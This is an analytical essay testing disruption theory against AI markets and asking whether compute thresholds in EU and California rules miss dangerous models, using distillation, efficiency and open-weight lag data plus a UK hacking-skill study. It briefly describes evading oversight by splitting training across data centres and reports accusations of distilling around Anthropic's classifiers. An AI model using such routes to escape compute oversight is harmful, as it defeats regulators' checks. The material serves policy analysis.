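The best evidence on changes of design comes from hard drives, the industry where Christensen began. In *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), King and Tucci used records of 174 organisations that made hard drives between 1976 and 1995. For each year, they estimated the probability that a firm would start making the next size of drive, given how much it had already sold in older sizes. They found that firms with more experience were more likely to enter the new market, and that the experience was worth more to firms that did enter. If serving existing customers blinded managers, the most experienced firms should have been the slowest to move. King and Tucci inferred that managers moved when they had something to gain.

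This does not quite refute Christensen, whose claim was that established firms lose their leadership. Danneels points out that King and Tucci did not examine who led the market after each change. He also cites a history by McKendrick, Doner and Haggard, who did examine leadership and found the full pattern, with entrants winning and incumbents failing, only in the move to 5.25-inch drives. Research by Henry Chesbrough, which Danneels also summarises, suggests that the outcome depended on the country. Established drive makers lost their lead in the United States but kept it in Japan, where experienced engineers seldom changed employers and start-ups found it harder to raise money.

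*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) offers the best statistical support for Christensen's basic observation, but explains it differently. It studies the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. According to a 2013 draft by Igami, across all the changes of drive size, only about half of established firms ever adopted the new size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. This is compatible with King and Tucci's result, because they compared firms already in the industry with each other, whereas Igami compared them with newcomers.

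Igami considered three possible reasons for the gap. An established firm might find innovation more expensive because of its age and size. It might hurry to enter the new market before rivals do. Or it might hesitate because a new product would take sales from its existing one, which economists call cannibalisation. Suppose a 3.5-inch drive would earn $10 million, including $6 million from customers who would otherwise buy the established firm's 5.25-inch drive. That firm would gain $4 million by launching it, while an entrant would gain the full $10 million.

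Igami separated these motives with a model in which every firm decides each year whether to keep its old product, add the new one or leave the industry, knowing that its rivals face similar choices. He estimated the costs that best explained the firms' choices, then reran the model with one motive removed at a time. Established firms had a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to hurry, but cannibalisation held them back. It accounts for at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between them and entrants. This suggests that many of the losing firms were well aware of the new drives and made a reasonable calculation about their own profits.

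### What Christensen's defenders can point to

Christensen first answered his critics by arguing that statistical measures are too blunt to capture disruption and that detailed case histories would support him. King and Baatartogtokh followed that approach and examined his own cases.

In a more careful later defence, their 2018 review, Christensen and colleagues accept that some incumbents survive and try to explain which ones do. An established firm can keep its position if it sets up a separate unit with its own methods and profit targets to pursue the cheap product. One newspaper studied by Clark Gilbert kept its lead in the move from print to the internet after doing this, while its competitors did not. Christensen and colleagues also now treat disruption as relative to each firm. The internet, for example, suited catalogue retailers, who already sold at a distance, but threatened shops.

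These refinements make the theory more plausible but harder to test. When an incumbent survives, a defender can say that the new product was never disruptive *to that firm*, or that the firm responded correctly. Only predictions made in advance avoid this problem, and there are a few. In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors forecast what would happen in six industries, and by the review's count they were right about four. Tossing a coin for each industry would get at least four right about a third of the time.

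Michael Raynor's experiments are better evidence. He used 48 ventures that Intel had launched internally. Researchers who did not know the outcomes read the business plans and applied a simple rule. They predicted success if a venture offered a sustaining innovation in a market where Intel was already established, or if it was disruptive and Intel had given it an independent unit. They predicted failure for the rest. Their predictions of survival were better than chance.

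Raynor then gave business students at three universities six disguised plans each and asked which ventures would survive. After some basic teaching about disruption, the students judged six more, and their predictions improved by a statistically significant margin. Christensen and his co-authors concede that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of success. Only about a tenth of the ventures survived, so predicting failure every time would have been right about nine times in ten. Christensen and his co-authors do not say in the review whether the students did better than that.

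Raynor's results suggest the theory is useful to a large company deciding how to organise a new venture. They don't show how often cheap entrants beat large companies, because every venture in the experiment belonged to a large company.

### Cheap AI models in 2026

The first of the four elements is plainly present in the AI market of 2026, because the leading companies keep releasing better models. Cheap alternatives have also found customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July, Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models. Businesses were choosing cheaper models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and keeping expensive ones for their hardest problems. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes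 the Firefox browser, said the cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks.

Four months later, the Republican chairs of two House committees described the same trend as a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

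However, heavy use on OpenRouter doesn't establish that cheap models are displacing incumbents, because developers go there to choose between models and are probably more sensitive to price than a large company with a contract. Share of use also overstates share of revenue. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 per cent of business queries and leave 5 per cent to OpenAI or Anthropic. If the open models charged a fiftieth as much per query, they would bring in 1.9 units of revenue (95 ÷ 50) for every 5 from the premium models, leaving the leading companies with about 72 per cent of the total.

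It is harder to say whether buyers have more capability than they need. Gautam Mukunda, a former protégé of Christensen's, argued that they do in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives carried in February 2026. His main example is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that some users loved for its warm style. They protested when OpenAI withdrew it, and Mukunda took this to mean that the newer models exceeded their needs. But by his own figures only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and they missed its warmth, so their protests are poor evidence that most customers have all the intelligence they can use.

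However, Mukunda also cites OpenAI's report that its customers' token consumption rose 320-fold in 2025, largely because newer models reason at length before they answer. He is concerned about what this costs the leading companies, but the increase also suggests that customers keep finding harder work for better models, much as users of local networks filled their extra bandwidth. Overshoot therefore seems real for summarising a document or answering a routine customer question, but doubtful for difficult programming or research.

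The leading companies have responded to cheap rivals, although Mukunda expected the enormous cost of researchers and data centres to keep them from matching those rivals. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of its earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Unlike Christensen's disk-drive makers, OpenAI was selling a cheaper version of its own best product within months, though it may be losing money by doing so.

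The leading companies have not floundered yet either. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which gives some support to Mukunda's worry about costs. If the company gets into trouble, rivals' prices will be only one possible cause.

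Some challengers also don't fit the theory's description of an inferior product. Axios describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, as a rival to the leading American models on key benchmarks. Selling a product that is nearly as good as the leader's for less is ordinary price competition. The theory fits better at the bottom of the market, where companies use much weaker models because the work is easy.

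### From markets to oversight

The argument that rules miss dangerous models does not assume that a cheap model will win the market, so evidence that cheap products rarely displace leading firms does little to weaken its four premises.

The forecast that ultrasound would displace radiation imaging failed because radiation imaging stayed ahead. But ultrasound became good enough for examining a fetus, and progress in X-rays and magnetic resonance imaging did not make it less useful for that. A model that always trails the frontier could likewise become good enough for a particular kind of fraud.

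The data from Sood and Tellis give a rough minimum for how often trailing products pass a fixed mark. About six of the 17 technologies that made lower attacks eventually overtook the dominant technology, even though it could keep improving. Those six, at least a third of the group, must also have passed the level the dominant technology had reached when they entered. Others may have passed that level without ever catching up. The figure comes from light bulbs and printers, over decades, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for AI. It does show that a technology that fails to disrupt the incumbent may still become good enough.

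The tests are more relevant to whether cheap models improve faster than the danger level rises. King and Baatartogtokh's experts repeatedly found that customers' needs grew as products improved. Similarly, the danger level rises when defenders fix software flaws, because a model then needs more capability to do harm. The comparison with customers doesn't hold where defenders can't raise that level.

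Sood and Tellis also found that most technologies stagnated for years and then jumped, rather than improving smoothly. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps and regained it after almost two decades. If AI models behave similarly, forecasts that extend a steady trend, such as Kembery's thousandfold fall in training costs over five years, could easily be wrong by years in either direction. No study of disruption helps show whether a model will reach the danger level while its training compute is still below the threshold, because disk drives and light bulbs had nothing like a legal limit on training.

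The business evidence suggests that overseers may be held back from acting, rather than failing to look in time. Christensen blamed leading firms' attention to their best customers. Igami found that much of their delay came from protecting existing profits, a motive that regulators don't have. King and Tucci found that firms with the right experience tended to act. The law school is probably the closest match to a regulator, because it could see online teaching coming but would have lost its accreditation by moving fully into it. California's officials are in much the same position with models below SB 53's threshold, and better monitoring would not fix that.

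The word "entrant" may also mislead regulators, because established firms introduced about half of the inferior technologies in Sood and Tellis's sample, and today's leading AI companies also sell cheap models. Some of the models that a compute threshold misses will therefore come from developers that regulators already watch because of their larger models.

In their tests, Sood and Tellis found that a new technology almost always brought a new kind of advantage, which a small group of buyers valued more than raw performance. The first flat screens, for example, had poor resolution but took up little space. Open-weight models offer control, because a company can customise one and keep its data on its own machines. This makes cheap models look more worrying, since a criminal values the same control and so has a reason to choose an open-weight model as soon as it can do the job, well before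 it matches the best closed ones.

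## How a model reaches frontier capability with less training compute

The hardest premise to establish in the case against compute thresholds is that a model can reach a dangerous level of capability while its training compute is below the threshold. Developers can achieve this by making training more efficient, training on a stronger model's outputs, continuing to train someone else's model, or letting the finished model do more computation on each question. People often list compression and training across scattered sites with these methods, but neither reduces training compute, and they cause regulators different problems.

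### Better methods and data

How soon better designs and training data bring a given capability below a fixed threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. A developer with R times less compute than the first to reach that capability can match it after

t = ln R ÷ ln g

years. The halving time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues estimated makes g about 2.7, which people usually round to 3. At g = 3, a tenfold gap closes in 2.1 years. The largest training run of known size, according to Epoch AI, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers could reproduce a capability that first appeared at that scale with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, after 1.5 years, and with less than the EU's 10^25 after 3.6.

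Anson Ho, the lead author of that estimate, now puts g much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is about 10 once post-training (everything after pre-training) is included, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, found rates of 16 to 60 among models from 2023 to 2025. Its forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

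| g | Basis | Years to close a tenfold gap | Years from 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 | Years from 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of both ranges | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | High end of MIRI's range | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

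A fixed EU threshold would therefore cover a danger first seen at Grok 4's scale for between nine months and five and a half years. It would cover dangers that first appear in larger models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If a capability first needed 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the compute required would take 5 years to fall below 10^25 FLOP if it fell threefold a year (g = 3), or 2.4 years if it fell tenfold a year (g = 10).

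Ho calls the evidence for his own estimate "pretty shoddy". A common method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measure how quickly that compute falls. Only a handful of models have each score, so this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, g would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

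A more serious problem is that the higher estimates probably include gains from distillation. When a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution looks like an improvement in efficiency. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress, so distillation probably doesn't explain all of it. But a g of 20 or 50 doesn't prove that a developer could have caught up without a stronger model to learn from.

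The formula also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at larger scales, developers below the threshold will gain less from them than the leaders. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, ten million times below the EU threshold, so they justify caution about g more than a correction to it.

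The cost of using a model is also falling, but this is a separate trend from the fall in training compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost also depends on chip prices and competition between companies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both influences by using only open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, and found an improvement of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside Epoch AI's eight-month halving of training compute and Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* started from the cost of running models, which can fall while training compute rises, so the similarity of the three figures is weaker evidence than it appears.

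### Too little time for efficiency alone

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, four months of progress cuts it by a factor of only 1.4 at g = 3 and 2.2 at g = 10. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need g to be 1,000 to catch up in four months through efficiency alone. To catch up in seven months, it would need g to be about 52, just above the top of Ho's range.

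DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a real example. On some tests it came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. At g = 3, closing that tenfold gap should have taken about two years.

Ho considers whether companies with less compute might invent better methods faster. A shortage of chips pushes them to be frugal, and DeepSeek's researchers have found important ways to save compute. But new methods have to be tested in experiments, which take most of the leading companies' compute, and those companies can also pay researchers more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined.

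Copying methods is easier than inventing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built their own reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training compute. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their methods. And even if a follower learns of a new method on the day a model is released, it still needs months to train its own model with it. Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. He thinks learning from the leaders' models is the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up.

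### Distillation

Distillation now means training a model, the student, on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The student learns from the worked solutions of the stronger model, the teacher, instead of having to find them by trial and error. This step can take very little training compute. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into other models. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that comes to 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than R1 took. The total must also include the student's earlier ordinary training, but the EU guidelines leave out the compute a rival used to train the teacher.

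How much compute distillation saves depends on how broad the student model's skills need to be. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9. Compared with ordinary training, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test.

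The saving is smaller across a wide range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Overall, he guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

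A danger level concerns particular skills, though, so the larger saving on narrow skills may matter most for oversight. Someone who wants a model only to find software flaws doesn't need it to be good at history. If finding flaws distils as well as mathematics does, a student model could reach the danger level with very little training compute while its general capability stayed far behind the frontier.

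American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times the number that was enough to distil R1. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve the open-weight Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips under American export controls, which would be another explanation for K3's performance.

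The Decoder suggests that K3's weaknesses support the first accusation. K3 came close to the leading American models on general tests, but scored less than half as well on a test of writing attacks on software. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so training data collected from Claude would contain few examples of them. This is consistent with the accusation but doesn't prove it, because a developer that had never used Claude but concentrated on ordinary programming might get the same pattern of scores.

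Distilling other developers' models can't account for all of K3. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot trained nine teachers of its own, covering three areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. Moonshot also created 51.2 million isolated computer environments in which its models could practise and take tests. Ho argues that a developer generally needs such large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many tasks, and that copying answers isn't enough.

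Companies can make distillation harder by blocking certain outputs, as Anthropic does with classifiers, or by selling their strongest models only to selected customers. Both measures have drawbacks for the companies, because programmers doing legitimate work also want a model's full answers, and ordinary customers' requests can look much like a distiller's. Keeping a model in-house removes the problem, but then the company can't sell access to it.

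### Building on a released model

A company can also skip most of the training by starting from an open-weight model, because another developer has already used the compute needed to train it. The company trains the published parameters further on its own data, and the resulting model keeps the general ability of the original and adds to it.

Cursor, a maker of programming tools, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor applied "continued pretraining & high-compute RL [reinforcement learning] training". *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Lee Robinson of Cursor said the compute was split one quarter to three quarters. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and, according to the same article, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was the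 quarter, Cursor used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^25.

On these figures, neither company used 10^25 FLOP alone, but training the finished model took more than that in total. Whether the model belongs in the EU's upper tier depends on whether the two amounts are counted together. Cursor would at least count as the provider of a new model, because it used three times the original model's compute and the Commission's threshold is one third of it. Few modifications met that threshold when the Commission set it in 2025.

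### More compute at the time of use

Users can have a reasoning model produce more reasoning before it answers, run a model many times and keep the best result, or let it work on a task for hours. Each method uses more compute per question to get better answers from the same parameters.

The EU's total includes the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses when it reasons. Caputo points out that the AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute used for training", and that including compute from the time of use would be quite a broad reading of those words. Reasoning uses little compute compared with a training run. British and American government evaluators let K3 use up to 100 million tokens per attempt in a test of hacking ability that The Decoder describes. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Nearly half a million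 such attempts would use as much compute as the EU threshold.

Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, which is equal to about two years of ordinary progress at g = 3. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. A frontier company's flagship can therefore have less training compute than the model it replaces. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-5.

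Users pay for the compute to run a model each time they give it a task. This limits a criminal with little money more than it limits a government or a large company, and a defender with a bigger budget can get more out of the same open-weight model. Likewise, tests run with a small token allowance can understate what a model below the threshold can do.

### Compression and scattered training

Compression makes a trained model easier to run. The most common method, quantisation, stores each parameter with less precision. Moonshot AI published K3 with most of its parameters stored in 4 bits each, according to the model's documentation, *Kimi K3*. At that precision, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at the more usual 16 bits. Quantisation doesn't change the number of parameters, so it didn't contribute to the fall in model size that Puri measured.

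Compressing a model doesn't change the compute used to train it, so a developer can't use compression to get under a threshold. Compression does let more people run the model without a cloud company's help. Willison reports that an enthusiast ran Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on an Apple machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about ten minutes, and generating 100 million tokens would take nearly two years. Someone who owns a capable model may therefore still be unable to use it for long tasks.

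Training spread over many sites uses at least as much compute as training at one site, and the law counts all of it, but the total is harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, another post by Ball from 2024, considers proposals that data centres check the identity of any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four data centres. Each supplies only 3 × 10^25, so none has to report the customer, even though the total is above California's threshold.

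Ball wasn't sure that training a model across scattered sites would work at scale, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. At 16 bits per parameter, one full update to a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. In a run with 20,000 such updates, the transfers alone would take about a year. Faster connections and methods that exchange less data can greatly reduce that time, and Ball noted that nearly everyone in the field wants such methods for ordinary commercial reasons. For now, scattered training mostly matters to a developer who intends to hide, and the leading open-weight developers announce their models publicly.

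### Open-weight models on either side of the thresholds

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* calls it the best open pre-trained model of its time and says it used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's compute presumption would have covered it but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was also well below the EU threshold.

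The leading open-weight models of 2026 are closer to it. For several of them, the number of active parameters is known but the number of training tokens has to be assumed. genaiassembling gives 104.2 billion active parameters for K3 and 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) gives 55 billion for Ergo, which Amazon released in December. The website Brain Drip gives 40 billion for GLM-5, an earlier relative of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The table shows each model's pre-training compute for 15 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used, and for 36 trillion, the highest figure among the Commission's examples.

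| Model | FLOP at 15 trillion tokens | FLOP at 36 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to pass 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 16 trillion |
| Amazon Ergo | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 42 trillion |

K3 is very probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would pass the threshold with barely more training data than Kimi K2 had, even before counting the compute for its nine teacher models and its reinforcement learning. If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, it trained K3 on about 50 trillion tokens, using about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ergo and V4 Pro could be above or below the threshold. GLM-5 was probably below it in pre-training, though heavy post-training could have pushed the total above it.

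None of the four models is likely to have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach it through pre-training alone, K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens and the others at least 300 trillion. Caputo cites an estimate that all the text in the world amounts to about 300 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning could in principle make up the difference, but even assuming K3 was pre-trained on 50 trillion tokens, its reinforcement learning would have had to use about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

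The training compute of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is unknown. If K3 is above the EU threshold and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, then K3.1 Pro is above it too. Z.ai may have changed the model's size between versions, so GLM-5.3's compute can't be inferred from GLM-5's figures.

Outsiders can also try to infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* checked this method on language models of known compute and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. An error of that size is enough to put the estimate for Ergo or V4 Pro on the wrong side of the EU threshold, and the method will tend to overestimate the compute used to train a distilled model. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out.

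K3 also gives some support to the case for compute thresholds. It has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, even though Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). In its technical report, as genaiassembling describes it, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers who rely on better post-training for models of the same size will converge with one another and fall further behind closed developers. Moonshot put K3's efficiency gain over K2, released a year earlier, at about 2.5 times, which is close to g = 3 and far below g = 20. The company seems to have kept up by combining ordinary efficiency progress with a much larger training run, which is why K3 probably falls under the EU's rules when K2 did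 not.

### Learning from the incumbent

K3 fits the theory of disruption poorly even on price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not offer its model as a cheaper substitute. Fortune reports that K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

Distillation departs further from Christensen's account. Makers of 5.25-inch disk drives improved their product with better components and their own engineering, and would have kept improving it if every 8-inch manufacturer had closed. A developer that distils gets part of its improvement from the leader's model. Each advance at the frontier gives it a better model to learn from, but if the leader stopped improving, distillation would stop helping at about the leader's level. Distillation is therefore useful for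 catching up with the leader but not for overtaking it, and catching up is enough to pass a fixed danger level.

The incumbent can also influence how quickly rivals catch up. Anthropic can refuse to answer questions that would teach a rival's model to attack software, whereas a disk-drive maker couldn't stop a rival from making smaller drives. Safeguards on frontier models may therefore limit dangerous skills in models that no threshold covers. If The Decoder is right about K3, safeguards have already had this effect once.

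The protection lasts only until an open-weight model acquires the skill some other way. Developers already use open-weight models as teachers. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. Anyone running an open-weight teacher on their own machines can collect as many unfiltered answers as their hardware can generate. Once one open-weight model reaches a danger level, developers can therefore use it to teach the skill to smaller and cheaper models, most of them trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

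## How far open-weight and small models trail the frontier

Much therefore depends on how long the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill takes to arrive. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding how much earlier a closed model first scored as high. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, partly because researchers calculate the lag differently.

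### Reading a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the top open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then, although neither model had changed. The top closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

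The open-weight lag is lowest when a new leading open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. If each new leader is L days behind at release and the next one follows T days later, the average lag is L + T/2. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out around the end of July, about 100 days before those of K3.1 Pro. If no other open-weight model overtook it in between, its lag grew to about 195 days and averaged about 145.

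The lag in months and the gap in points can also move in opposite directions. In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 scored about 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, while OpenAI's new GPT-4o scored 128. The gap was only 3 points because closed models had been improving slowly, but the lag was 14 months, since DeepSeek-V2 had only just matched the 14-month-old GPT-4. In early 2026 the average gap was 8 points, but the average lag was only four months because closed models were improving much faster. The lag is the more relevant measure for defenders who need time to prepare, while the gap is more relevant for those who rely on having a better model than the attacker.

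### General capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier since January 2023 was about three months, or 7 points on its index. The gap had sometimes closed, as when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for the year so far, which it called slightly larger. The two figures are poor evidence that the lag grew, because the earlier estimate had a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch had since switched from averaging across score levels to averaging across days.

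Both figures depend on a lenient definition of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. In the 2026 study, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), but its uncertainty range of 148 to 159 included the scores of several closed models from 2026.

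Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason, and narrowing once others work out how it was done. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. The lag behind the newest closed model could still be steady or even growing, because the leaders keep improving after the first model of an era comes out.

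By Epoch's estimates, a level of general capability that first appeared in a model trained with far more compute than California's threshold was available below the EU's threshold within seven months. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2. Epoch puts Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate it marks as speculative. It puts K2.5's at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about twice what the model's reported token count implies but still below the EU's threshold. On these figures, K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about an eighty-sixth of the compute. Even the highest estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency would not account for so large a reduction in that time. Part of the explanation must be that xAI used its compute inefficiently, since OpenAI needed far less for GPT-5.

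### The UK study of hacking skills

General scores are only a rough guide to danger. The most thorough work on a specific dangerous skill is about hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models. The two, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, looked likely to lead the field when they came out.

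The first part used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled software does or breaking weak encryption. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited someone technical with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

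The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then.

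AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls in a network, the result is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan.

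The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
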